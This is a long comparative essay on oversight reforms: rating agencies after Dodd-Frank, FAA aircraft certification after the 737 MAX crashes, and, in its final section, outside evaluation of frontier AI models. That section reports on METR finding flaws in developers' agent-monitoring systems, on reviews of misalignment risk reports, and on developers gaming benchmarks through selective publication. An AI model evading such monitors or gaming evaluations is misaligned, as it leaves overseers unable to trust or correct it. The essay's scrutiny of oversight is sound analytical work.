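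The attempt to make agencies legally liable failed within days. Auditors can be liable as experts if their opinions in the official documents for a public bond sale are wrong. The act ended rating agencies' exemption from this liability. But an issuer needs an expert's consent to include an opinion, and the agencies refused. SEC rules also required the documents for asset-backed securities to disclose their ratings, so issuers had no lawful way to sell these securities to the public. After Ford's finance company asked for help, SEC staff agreed on 22 July 2010, the day after the president signed the act, not to pursue issuers that left the ratings out. They extended this relief indefinitely in November, and the agencies went on rating the securities without accepting the liability.

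Another part of the act, which made it easier to sue an agency for fraud, survived, but the largest penalties for the pre-2008 ratings came under older laws. S&P agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to the Justice Department and a group of states, and Moody's agreed in 2017 to pay about $864 million. These large settlements came eight to ten years after the mass downgrades.

The SEC had also tried to help rival agencies expose inflated ratings. Under a rule that took effect just before the act, the issuer of a structured product must post the data on a website for other registered agencies when it gives that data to the agency it hired. The other agencies can then publish their own ratings without the issuer's permission. They have rarely done so, probably because nobody pays for such a rating and a harsh one might offend a future client.

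Congress also removed the agencies' exemption from a rule against sharing inside information selectively. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank's Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (2017) notes that the agencies expected little change in their access to companies' private information. They could still receive it if they promised to keep it confidential.

The act created an office within the SEC to examine every registered agency each year, and the office did carry out these inspections. In 2013 its inspectors found that one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own rating methods, according to Carrier Management (2013). Four of the smaller agencies had failed to keep analysts separate from the business side. Five years later inspectors were still finding agencies that did not follow their own criteria (ThinkAdvisor, *SEC Credit Ratings Exam Report Details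 Compliance Snafus*, 2018).

This was an important fault to look for, because Griffin and Tang had found an agency approving far larger AAA layers than its own model supported. But the law bars the SEC from regulating the agencies' methods, so an agency with a bad model can pass an inspection by applying it consistently. The 2013 report also did not name the agencies at fault, so investors could not avoid them.

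The boldest proposal never took effect. Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker wanted a board made up mostly of investors to choose which agency would give each structured product its first rating, much as researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors to plants. The Senate voted for the plan in May 2010, but the final act required the SEC to study it first. SEC staff published the study, which appears in the SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*, in December 2012. The SEC held a public discussion the following year and took the plan no further. Critics had argued that agencies guaranteed a share of the work would have less reason to do it well, and that investors might mistake the board's choice for official approval.

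### Lower ratings, but not clearly better ones

*Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015), the best-known study of the act's effects, compared corporate bond ratings before and after the act passed, and its results are discouraging. Afterwards the agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, meaning junk ratings for companies that did not default within a year. Their downgrades also became less informative, judging by the smaller reactions in bond and share prices.

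If the threat of penalties had made the agencies more careful, their ratings might still have fallen, but there should have been fewer false warnings and investors should have learned more from a downgrade. Dimitrov and colleagues think the agencies were protecting themselves instead. They draw on a model by Stephen Morris (2001), in which an honest adviser worries about seeming biased. If people suspect that an agency favours issuers, a high rating adds to that suspicion even when the bond deserves it, so the agency sometimes gives a lower rating than it believes is right. Investors then learn less from a low rating, because they can't tell whether it reflects bad news or the agency's caution.

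As a hypothetical example, suppose an agency rates 1,000 companies, of which 25 will default within a year. It rates 100 companies junk, including 20 of the 25 that will default. If it becomes more cautious without learning anything new, it might rate 150 companies junk, including 22 of the 25. The chance that a junk-rated company defaults falls from 20% to about 15%. A pension fund that cares mainly about avoiding defaults might welcome the change, since the agency now misses three defaults instead of five. But 48 more companies that won't default within the year have to pay junk rates to borrow.

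Dimitrov and colleagues tested their explanation by comparing industries and found larger changes where Fitch had a small market share. Moody's and S&P should have more reputation to protect in those industries, which fits Becker and Milbourn's finding that the two agencies' ratings became less accurate where Fitch grew.

The caution may also have had harmful effects outside the bond market. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested less after the act than similar companies with no rating. They attribute this to the companies' fear of a further downgrade.

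The evidence is mixed. In *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* (2017), Ed deHaan found that corporate ratings mostly performed better after the crisis, but investors relied on them less. If investors had lost faith in the agencies because of the mortgage ratings, prices would have reacted less to downgrades even if the downgrades were as good as before, but that would not explain the extra false warnings.

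A larger limitation is that both studies concern corporate bonds, which the agencies had rated fairly well before 2008. Congress was mainly worried about structured products, whose ratings had caused the trouble. The act could have made corporate ratings too cautious and still improved ratings of structured products, and these studies would not have detected that improvement.

### The rating business today

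Moody's, S&P and Fitch still dominate the market, as they did before the crisis. In June 2008 they had issued almost 99% of all outstanding ratings, according to Darcy. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* later put their share at about 95%, and the Congressional Research Service (2024) reported that they took 91% of the industry's revenue. The SEC counted 11 registered agencies in June 2026. In March 2026, Egan-Jones quoted SEC figures that gave S&P 50% of 2.11 million ratings and Moody's 31.7%. Most of these ratings are for government debt, so the totals don't show how much business smaller agencies have won in structured products.

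Issuers still pay for most ratings, and the old pressures have not disappeared. In 2022 S&P paid $20 million to settle SEC charges over a mortgage security it had rated in 2017. According to the SEC, staff who managed the client relationship had tried to influence the analysts. S&P reported the episode itself, so its internal controls had at least some effect. In 2024 six agencies, including the three largest, paid more than $49 million in total for failing to keep staff messages about ratings. Without those messages, inspectors would struggle to find other attempts to influence analysts.

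### Ratings that nobody else can see

The newest test comes from private credit, mainly loans that investment funds and other non-bank lenders make directly to companies. American life insurers have bought a great deal of it, often relying on private letter ratings, which an agency gives to the issuer or a few investors and does not publish. The Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025) explains that these ratings help determine how much capital an insurer must hold against losses. State insurance regulators set the capital formula through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), so the removal of ratings from federal rules did not affect it.

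A higher rating therefore still saves an insurer money, even if it is inaccurate. Life insurers' privately rated holdings have grown from $46 billion to $481 billion, or from 1.5% to 12% of their bond portfolios, according to figures in Institutional Investor.

In 2024 the NAIC published a comparison of private ratings with its own analysts' assessments of the same investments. The private ratings were nearly three steps higher on average. Fitch used the results to criticise smaller competitors, including KBRA (formerly Kroll). The NAIC then took the comparison off its website, but Fitch stood by its criticism and said earlier NAIC studies had reached similar conclusions.

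The comparison covered few investments, and they were not a random sample. If insurers bought private ratings mainly when they disagreed with the NAIC's analysts, the comparison would exaggerate the usual gap. The analysts could also have been too strict.

Actual losses are a better test. *Rating Without Market Discipline* (2026), by Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School, found that privately rated assets were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated ones with the same grade, according to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*. They estimate that insurers may need up to $4.5 billion more capital a year. That is less than 1% of the privately rated holdings, so the problem they describe is not yet as large as the one with mortgage ratings.

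In a reply for KBRA, Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026) argue that the evidence supports a narrower conclusion. KBRA's *Unpublished Ratings* adds that the agency uses the same methods and analysts for private and published ratings. KBRA earns money from private ratings, which doesn't make it wrong. But using the same methods would not prevent bias from ratings shopping, and outsiders find that bias much harder to notice when the ratings are unpublished.

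Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a change in the capital rules that led some life insurers to buy more privately rated bonds. They found inflated ratings even when they compared bonds from the same issuer, so differences between issuers cannot explain the result. The privately rated bonds also paid more interest than other bonds with the same grade. Some of the extra interest may compensate insurers for holding bonds that are hard to sell, but it also suggests that the insurers knew the bonds were riskier than their ratings implied.

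This fits Cole and Cooley's argument that regulated investors may prefer inflated ratings. An insurer that buys a bond with an inflated rating gets a higher return and needs less capital, while its policyholders bear part of the risk without ever seeing the rating.

### Egan-Jones changes customers

The recent history of Egan-Jones shows why making investors pay would not be enough. Its ratings had compared well with those that issuers paid for. It now also sells private ratings, and in 2025 one insurance company wanted so many by the end of the year that Egan-Jones expected to get more than 10% of its revenue from that client. An SEC rule bars an agency from rating anything at the request of a client that large, so Egan-Jones asked for an exemption, calling the insurer's request unusual and unlikely to recur.

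The SEC (2026) refused in March. It reasoned that such a client could exert substantial influence, and that unpublished ratings could increase the danger because few outsiders can question them. It also noted that in 2022 it had found Egan-Jones in wilful violation of the same rule. Egan-Jones settled that case without admitting or denying the finding.

The SEC had been more lenient with Kroll and Morningstar. It temporarily exempted them from the rule in 2011 and 2012, as they moved from charging investors towards charging issuers, because it wanted the large agencies to face more competition. Both firms published their ratings, and several agencies often rated the same deal. Even so, the SEC made two small firms more dependent on large clients in order to help them grow.

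On the same day in March, the SEC questioned whether Egan-Jones had the resources to "consistently produce credit ratings with integrity" in two further markets, asset-backed securities and government debt. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative Proceedings* (2026) cites findings from the annual inspections, so those findings can have consequences even when the public does not see them. Egan-Jones defended its resources (Alternative Credit Investor, *Egan-Jones defends resources after SEC questions ratings ability*, 2026), but the SEC rejected its application in August. Egan-Jones (2026) said it expected to resolve the concerns and that the decision did not affect its existing registrations or its NAIC recognition. It can therefore keep providing private ratings of companies for insurers.

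### Can the insurance regulators check for themselves?

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, has warned that private ratings of American insurers' investments may be systematically inflated (Harris and Healy, 2025, *BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings*). It was concerned that if agencies cut many of these ratings at once in a crisis, insurers would suddenly need more capital and might all try to sell assets that few people want to buy.

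The NAIC has begun to rely less on the agencies. Since January 2026 its analysts have been able to challenge an individual rating they think is at least three steps too high. In September it announced further checks on ratings and valuations (Rodriguez, 2026, *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules*). It also defended its supervision of private credit in a reply to Senator Elizabeth Warren (Claims Journal, 2026, *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren*). Life insurers are resisting a related change to the capital rules for asset-backed securities (St. Clair, 2026, *NAIC proposal hints at wider scrutiny of insurer investments*).

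A white paper from ICLE, a law and economics research centre, argues that stricter rules could keep insurers out of useful investments and raise costs without making insurers safer. But the power to challenge ratings does not require every insurer to hold more capital. The NAIC's analysts can ask for the documents behind a suspicious rating and judge the loan themselves, which ordinary investors cannot do when they never see the rating. The NAIC will need enough staff to do this for thousands of investments, and it will have to choose which ones to examine without waiting for an insurer or its rating agency to point out doubtful ones.

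## Did certification reform change how aircraft are approved?

Boeing kept its role in certification after the two 737 MAX crashes, much as issuers continued to choose their rating agencies after 2010. In December 2020, a month after the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers' employees still act for the FAA under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), but the law gave the agency more control over them and more information about the designs they work on.

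Since then the FAA has restored Boeing's authority to clear finished aircraft for delivery and approved two new MAX models. The new models' approval is better evidence of whether the reform worked, because the original MAX's fatal flaw was in its design, not its manufacturing.

### What Congress required

Many of the act's rules respond to particular failures in the MAX's approval:

| Problem with the original MAX | What the 2020 act requires |
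|---|---|
| FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS | Manufacturers must disclose how automated flight systems work and fail, and any bad handling that software has to correct |
| Boeing assumed that pilots would react within four seconds | The FAA must check such assumptions before it delegates a safety assessment |
| Boeing chose most of the employees who acted for the FAA | The FAA must approve or reject each one |
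| Those employees found it hard to speak to FAA engineers | The FAA must assign them advisers, and nobody may stop the two sides from talking |
| Boeing had promised Southwest a lower price if pilots needed simulator training | Manufacturers may not offer buyers financial incentives tied to pilot training |
| Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS | Manuals must describe automated flight controls and explain what to do when they fail |

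The disclosure rule would have covered MCAS, which was meant to correct the aircraft's handling. According to the Congressional Research Service, manufacturers must also disclose relevant facts they discover later, and the FAA must look for novel or unusual systems at several points in a project. The agency would therefore have had more than one chance to learn that MCAS had become four times as powerful, although it still depends on manufacturers to tell it the truth.

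The fine for hiding safety-critical information is at most $1 million per violation, which would hardly have deterred Boeing with the Southwest contract at stake. Criminal law was a bigger threat. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion over a federal fraud conspiracy charge related to the MAX.

The act also forbids a manufacturer's supervisors from interfering with employees who act for the FAA. It defines interference as "blatant or egregious" behaviour such as harassment or threats, though giving these employees other work that conflicts with their certification duties can also count. The manufacturer must tell the FAA about each complaint and the outcome of the investigation. Congress also extended airline workers' whistleblower protections to manufacturers' employees.

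The reform act also repealed Congress's 2018 instructions to the FAA to speed up certification and make full use of its power to delegate. It banned paying FAA staff bonuses for meeting certification deadlines. Carpenter's studies of last-minute drug approvals give some reason to think these changes were wise.

### The deadline that Congress waived

The original MAX had no modern crew-alerting system. The act barred the FAA from approving any new airliner without one after December 2022. Two more models, the small MAX 7 and the large MAX 10, were still uncertified by then, and Congress waived the rule for both. Boeing had argued that pilots would be safer if every MAX had the same kind of cockpit.

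As a condition of the waiver, Congress required Boeing to add a system that handles false angle-of-attack readings, which triggered MCAS in both crashes, and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. According to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026), new 737s must have these protections from October 2027, and airlines must add them to existing MAX aircraft by October 2029.

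This was stricter in one respect than the original rule, which would not have applied to aircraft already in service. But the deadlines depended on when the FAA certified the MAX 10, so every delay to that model also postponed the improvements to the others. The deadline for airlines to finish the work falls eleven years after the Lion Air crash.

### Pressure without threats

The act required the FAA to set up a panel of outside experts within 30 days to examine how manufacturers used their delegated powers. The panel first met in March 2023, more than two years later. It read over 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, conducted more than 250 interviews and reported on 26 February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

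Boeing had reorganised the management of its ODA unit, the group of employees who act for the FAA. The panel thought this had reduced but not eliminated managers' opportunities to interfere with these employees or retaliate against them. Boeing still set their salaries and ranked them for furloughs (temporary layoffs). Some interviewees, including members of the unit, doubted that they could report a safety problem without suffering for it.

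The legal ban on interference may not help much here. It clearly prohibits a manager from shouting at an engineer for rejecting a design, but a manager who gives her a smaller pay rise six months later can offer many plausible explanations. Interviews cannot establish how often this happens, and the panel was partly concerned about what the arrangement made possible. But even if no manager intends to punish her, an engineer who expects to lose money by being strict has a reason to be lenient.

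The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. It also criticised Boeing for giving too little attention to how pilots would behave, a central weakness in the case for MCAS. The FAA accepted all 53 in September 2024, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). Agreeing to recommendations is easy, however, and the FAA had accepted the inspector general's too.

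### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 about six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a fuselage cover that fills an exit opening the airline does not need. Escaping air pulled passengers' belongings out of the aircraft, but the pilots landed safely and the only injuries were minor ones to eight people.

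The four bolts that should have held the door plug in place were missing before the flight, according to the NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025). In September 2023, workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug to repair rivets without filling in the required paperwork. Someone closed it the next day, when none of the technicians assigned to that job was working. Because there was no record of the opening, inspectors didn't check the plug afterwards.

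The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed Boeing for failing to train, guide and supervise its workers adequately. It also found that the FAA had not made Boeing fix "repetitive and systemic" problems with how it removed parts. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, said she had "lots of questions about where the FAA was", according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB finds systemic failures with FAA, Boeing led to Alaska Airlines door*. The Transportation Department's inspector general had already concluded in October 2024 that the FAA's processes for finding and resolving Boeing's production problems were ineffective.

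The FAA took over issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX from Boeing in 2019, and its own staff cleared this aircraft for delivery, so the accident cannot be blamed on Boeing's power to certify its own aircraft. The FAA staff had no stake in the sale but still missed the fault, presumably because the bolts were out of sight and the records gave no reason to look for them.

Part of the 2020 reform was also late. Congress had told the FAA to issue a rule by about January 2023 requiring manufacturers to run safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and controlling risks. A year after that date, Boeing's system was still voluntary. The NTSB found that the system was inadequate and that the FAA did not formally oversee it.

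After the accident the FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month. It also sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged violations, including those related to the accident, according to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. A production limit can cost a manufacturer far more than a fine of that size. But in 2024 Boeing built well below the limit anyway, partly because of a strike.

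### Boeing and the FAA take turns

Boeing kept its ODA throughout this period, and the FAA renewed it for three years in 2022 and again in 2025. But the company had lost the authority to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX and, from 2022, for the 787 Dreamliner, which had its own production problems.

The FAA returned this authority in two steps. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some of these aircraft in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). In July 2026, the FAA reported that over eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" whether it or Boeing issued the certificates (FAA, 2026). Boeing regained full authority for both aircraft on 20 July. By then the FAA had raised the monthly limit on MAX production to 47 (Funk, 2026).

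In one way, the alternating weeks provided a good comparison between Boeing's inspectors and the FAA's. Both handled similar aircraft from the same factories, and a fixed schedule is much fairer than letting Boeing pick which aircraft to certify. If Boeing's inspectors had been anywhere near as lenient as the auditors hired by plants in Gujarat, they would probably have recorded noticeably fewer faults than the FAA's.

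But similar totals do not show how many faults both sides missed. To estimate that, both would have to inspect the same aircraft without seeing each other's results. Suppose each found 40 faults, and 32 were on both lists. The FAA's inspectors would have caught 80% of the faults that Boeing's inspectors found, which suggests they catch about 80% of all faults. There would then be about 50 faults in total. The two lists together would contain 48 of them, leaving about two undiscovered. If only 20 faults were on both lists, the same reasoning would give a total of 80, with 20 undiscovered. Inspectors working in alternate weeks would report about 40 faults each in either case, so comparing their totals would not distinguish the two.

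Even a double inspection would underestimate the number of faults that are hard for everyone to see. Two inspectors who rely on the same incomplete records will both fail to look behind the same panel, just as Moody's and S&P could both be wrong about house prices.

Dangerous faults are also so rare that a short trial would provide little evidence about them. Suppose that in one aircraft in 1,000, Boeing's inspectors missed a dangerous fault that FAA inspectors would have caught. If Boeing certified 200 aircraft during the trial, there would be an 82% chance that none of them had such a fault.

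Boeing's inspectors also knew which weeks were theirs and that the company would regain its authority if the results were good. The trial is therefore better evidence of how they behave during a trial than of how they will behave now that it is over. The FAA's announcement left out the number of aircraft and faults, so outsiders cannot judge how close the results were.

The FAA may still have been right to return the authority. The agency argues that its inspectors can do more good earlier in production, and the door plug case supports this. An inspector on the factory floor in September 2023 might have noticed workers opening the plug without paperwork, but by the time the aircraft was ready for delivery there was little to notice. But this works only if the FAA uses the time it saves to watch the factories. It could also keep repeating a random sample of Boeing's final inspections, which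 would take much less time than doing half of them.

### Two new designs

An airworthiness certificate confirms that one aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to operate. Even a perfect final inspection would have found that MCAS matched the design the FAA had approved. The agency's reviews of the MAX 7 and MAX 10 are the closest thing to a test of whether it now examines designs more carefully.

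The FAA approved the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026. The FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, pilot behaviour and other novel or critical matters. The agency failed to do this with MCAS. But this is the FAA's own account, and it gives no figure to compare with the 87% of certification plans that the agency had delegated to Boeing by late 2016.

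The changes to the aircraft are stronger evidence. Before approving the MAX 7, the FAA required new flight-control software, better cockpit alerts and a redesigned engine anti-ice system. The old anti-ice system could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it.

The MAX 10 followed on 20 October, more than nine years after Boeing unveiled it. Ryan describes it as the first commercial aircraft to meet the full requirements of the 2020 act, although Congress had exempted it from the rule on crew alerting. Boeing reported nearly 1,000 test flights. It had 1,555 orders for the MAX 10, over 30% of its outstanding MAX orders, so it had a strong reason to want a quick decision.

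*Die 737-MAX-Familie ist komplett* (2026) reports that a software fault came to light only weeks before the approval, and that the FAA wanted to examine it before deciding. The fault affected automatic navigation when pilots abandon certain landings and go around. The FAA concluded that it was not a safety concern and granted the approval. The agency's decision-makers at least knew about this problem before they signed, unlike with the redesigned MCAS.

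These two approvals suggest that the FAA now examines Boeing's designs more closely, but not that the act is the reason. After 346 deaths and years of hearings, the agency would have scrutinised any new MAX closely under the old law too. The long delays do not prove that the review was better either, since some of the time went on fixing problems and some may have been wasted. A less famous aircraft, approved once attention to the crashes has faded, would be a harder test of the new rules. It is also too early to judge these designs by their safety records, because airlines have only just begun to receive the aircraft or are still waiting for them.

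### Regulators abroad

Boeing also needs foreign regulators to accept the MAX 10 before it can deliver the aircraft to many of its customers. Johnsson and Slutsken (2026) report in *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10* that Canadian and European regulators were in the final stages of their reviews in early December. Both regulators had pressed for some of the model's new safety features after the crashes. Transport Canada had been running its own test flights near Seattle and expected to finish in early 2027.

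This arrangement works in the opposite way to ratings shopping, because a manufacturer that wants to sell in Canada has to satisfy Transport Canada even if the FAA is already satisfied. The strictest regulator therefore has the most influence over the design. That can be expensive if the strictest regulator is mistaken, and it gives no protection if the others copy the first. Foreign regulators relied heavily on the FAA's work when they approved the original MAX in 2017, and they also missed the danger of MCAS. This time the Canadians have flown the MAX 10 themselves, and Boeing's first customer for it, the Canadian airline WestJet, is waiting for their decision.

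## Which of these failures can already be seen in AI oversight?

Boeing cannot deliver a new type of aircraft until the FAA has approved its design. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, need no such approval to release them in the United States. Outsiders can examine these models closely only if the developers let them.

### Who checks AI models now

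Developers do most of the checking themselves. Their staff test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and for misalignment, a tendency to act against the intentions of the people in charge. They then compare the results with a safety policy that the company also wrote.

The best-known outside evaluator is METR, an American non-profit. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) puts METR's staff at about 35, while Anthropic, one of the developers METR evaluates, employs thousands. METR is not short of money, since its *Updates* list commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

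METR's access to AI companies varies a great deal. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and see non-public information over four weeks. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's statements. In a smaller exercise, one METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. A METR employee and a colleague from another group, Redwood Research, later spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

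Governments have evaluators too. Britain's AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose predecessor received $10 million from Congress in 2024. Both began testing models under voluntary agreements, without the power to demand access or stop a release.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products. When a developer shares more, it usually does so under a private contract and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The paper proposes four levels of assurance and places the best current practice at the lowest. At the highest, which is not yet feasible, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Several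 of the researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI or hope to audit it, so they have an interest in more auditing, but their low rating of current practice applies to their own organisations too.

Each of the six failure patterns counts as observed in AI oversight only if it has affected a check of an AI system in a documented case. It counts as plausible if the conditions for it exist but nobody has documented a case. A resemblance to what happened at Boeing or Moody's is not enough for either grade.

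### Choosing and paying the checker: observed

An evaluator can examine a developer from the inside only if the developer invites it. Gyges argues that METR is no real check on Anthropic because Anthropic can withdraw the invitation. He also doubts METR's independence. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also received $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND. That money came from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

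Gyges shows that METR has reasons to be lenient, but not that it has been lenient. In May 2026, METR published its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 of its own staff.

Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, six METR employees received company hardware, a workspace and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic gave up any veto over their published risk analysis. So at least one evaluator criticised a developer without losing the developer's business, but outsiders do not know which evaluators the developers have chosen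 not to invite.

The clearest problem with funding involved a mathematics test. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that it kept secret so that developers could not train their models on the answers. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. In January 2025 it emerged that OpenAI owned the problems it had paid for and could see most of the solutions. Some of the mathematicians who had written the problems said they had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open, and said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement earlier.

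OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch kept some back to test OpenAI's models independently. Nobody has shown that OpenAI cheated. When Epoch tested the public release of o3 in April 2025, the model solved only about 10% of the problems, but OpenAI had tested a different version in December and may have used more computing power and a different selection of problems. The payment may not have changed any score, but for several weeks readers could not know who had paid.

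Developers can also choose which result to publish. Chatbot Arena ranks models by showing users two anonymous answers and asking which they prefer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the highest score would have been about two standard errors too high on average. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with publicly available weights together received 30%. Developers can use this data to train models to do well on the leaderboard.

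Some of the study's researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard, and Arena's operators replied that any company was free to test as many versions as it liked. But an episode from April 2025 does not depend on the study's statistics. Meta advertised a second-place ranking for an experimental version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation, but the version it released to the public came 32nd when Arena tested it.

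FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena measure ability, and safety evaluations might be different. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders usually cannot tell whether someone softened or withheld negative findings. Selective publication of safety results is therefore plausible but has not been observed.

### Depending on the developer's knowledge: observed

Under delegated certification, the FAA wrote the rules and decided how much of the work to leave to Boeing's employees. Boeing could not change the FAA's definition of a catastrophic failure. An AI developer that assesses its own models has more freedom, because it can also change its own standards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, explained why the company thought the risk of catastrophe from its models was low. It also listed changes to the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for chemical and biological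 weapons. Such changes may be sensible in a young science.

METR has already questioned one of Anthropic's judgements about these thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

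METR's review of another part of the August report shows most clearly how an outside checker depends on the developer. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's argument that misaligned models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that METR received later, and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

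Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment running through all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from most kinds of misalignment. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and to the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

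An assurance that depends on a model's limited capabilities becomes less useful as models improve. The review came out on 20 October, more than three months after the date the report covered. By then METR had published a summary of its tests of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks.

The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who had read only the public report would have had no way of knowing this. Anthropic had a reasonable motive for withholding some details, since a list of ways to disable its monitoring could help an attacker, or a future model that had seen the list in training. But readers still have to trust METR about evidence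 they cannot see.

Deeper access has not removed this problem. METR's first review of this kind, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), was brief, covered a single document and was published in full. METR compared redacted and unredacted drafts and judged the redactions justified on balance. It saw far more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. Such redactions may be hard to avoid, because a developer's most informative records can also be the most useful to its rivals.

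### Deadlines and commercial pressure: observed, with some exceptions

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with several months in the past. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous abilities emerged only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. METR said it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple supporting software, so its results may have understated what the model could do.

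Developers have also loosened commitments that might have slowed them down. That same month, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a critic's complaint that Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

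AI companies do not always yield to commercial pressure. Amodei listed a delay to the Mythos model among the steps Anthropic had taken for safety at a cost to its business. Mowshowitz accepts that these steps were costly but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents.

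These examples suggest that developers sometimes delay a model for safety, but they don't show how often developers do so when they should. The public may hear about a delayed model but not about one that passed because its testers ran out of time.

### Rules that make approval valuable: not found

Unlike a high bond rating, a good AI evaluation has no special legal value in the United States and does not entitle a developer to sell anything. A high place on a leaderboard can attract customers, but they are free to stop trusting a ranking that turns out to be unreliable. This could change if audits become compulsory.

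### Late and shared errors: observed

Anthropic has disclosed several mistakes that went unnoticed for months. In one case, it ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company disclosed this in its August report, where it also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment.

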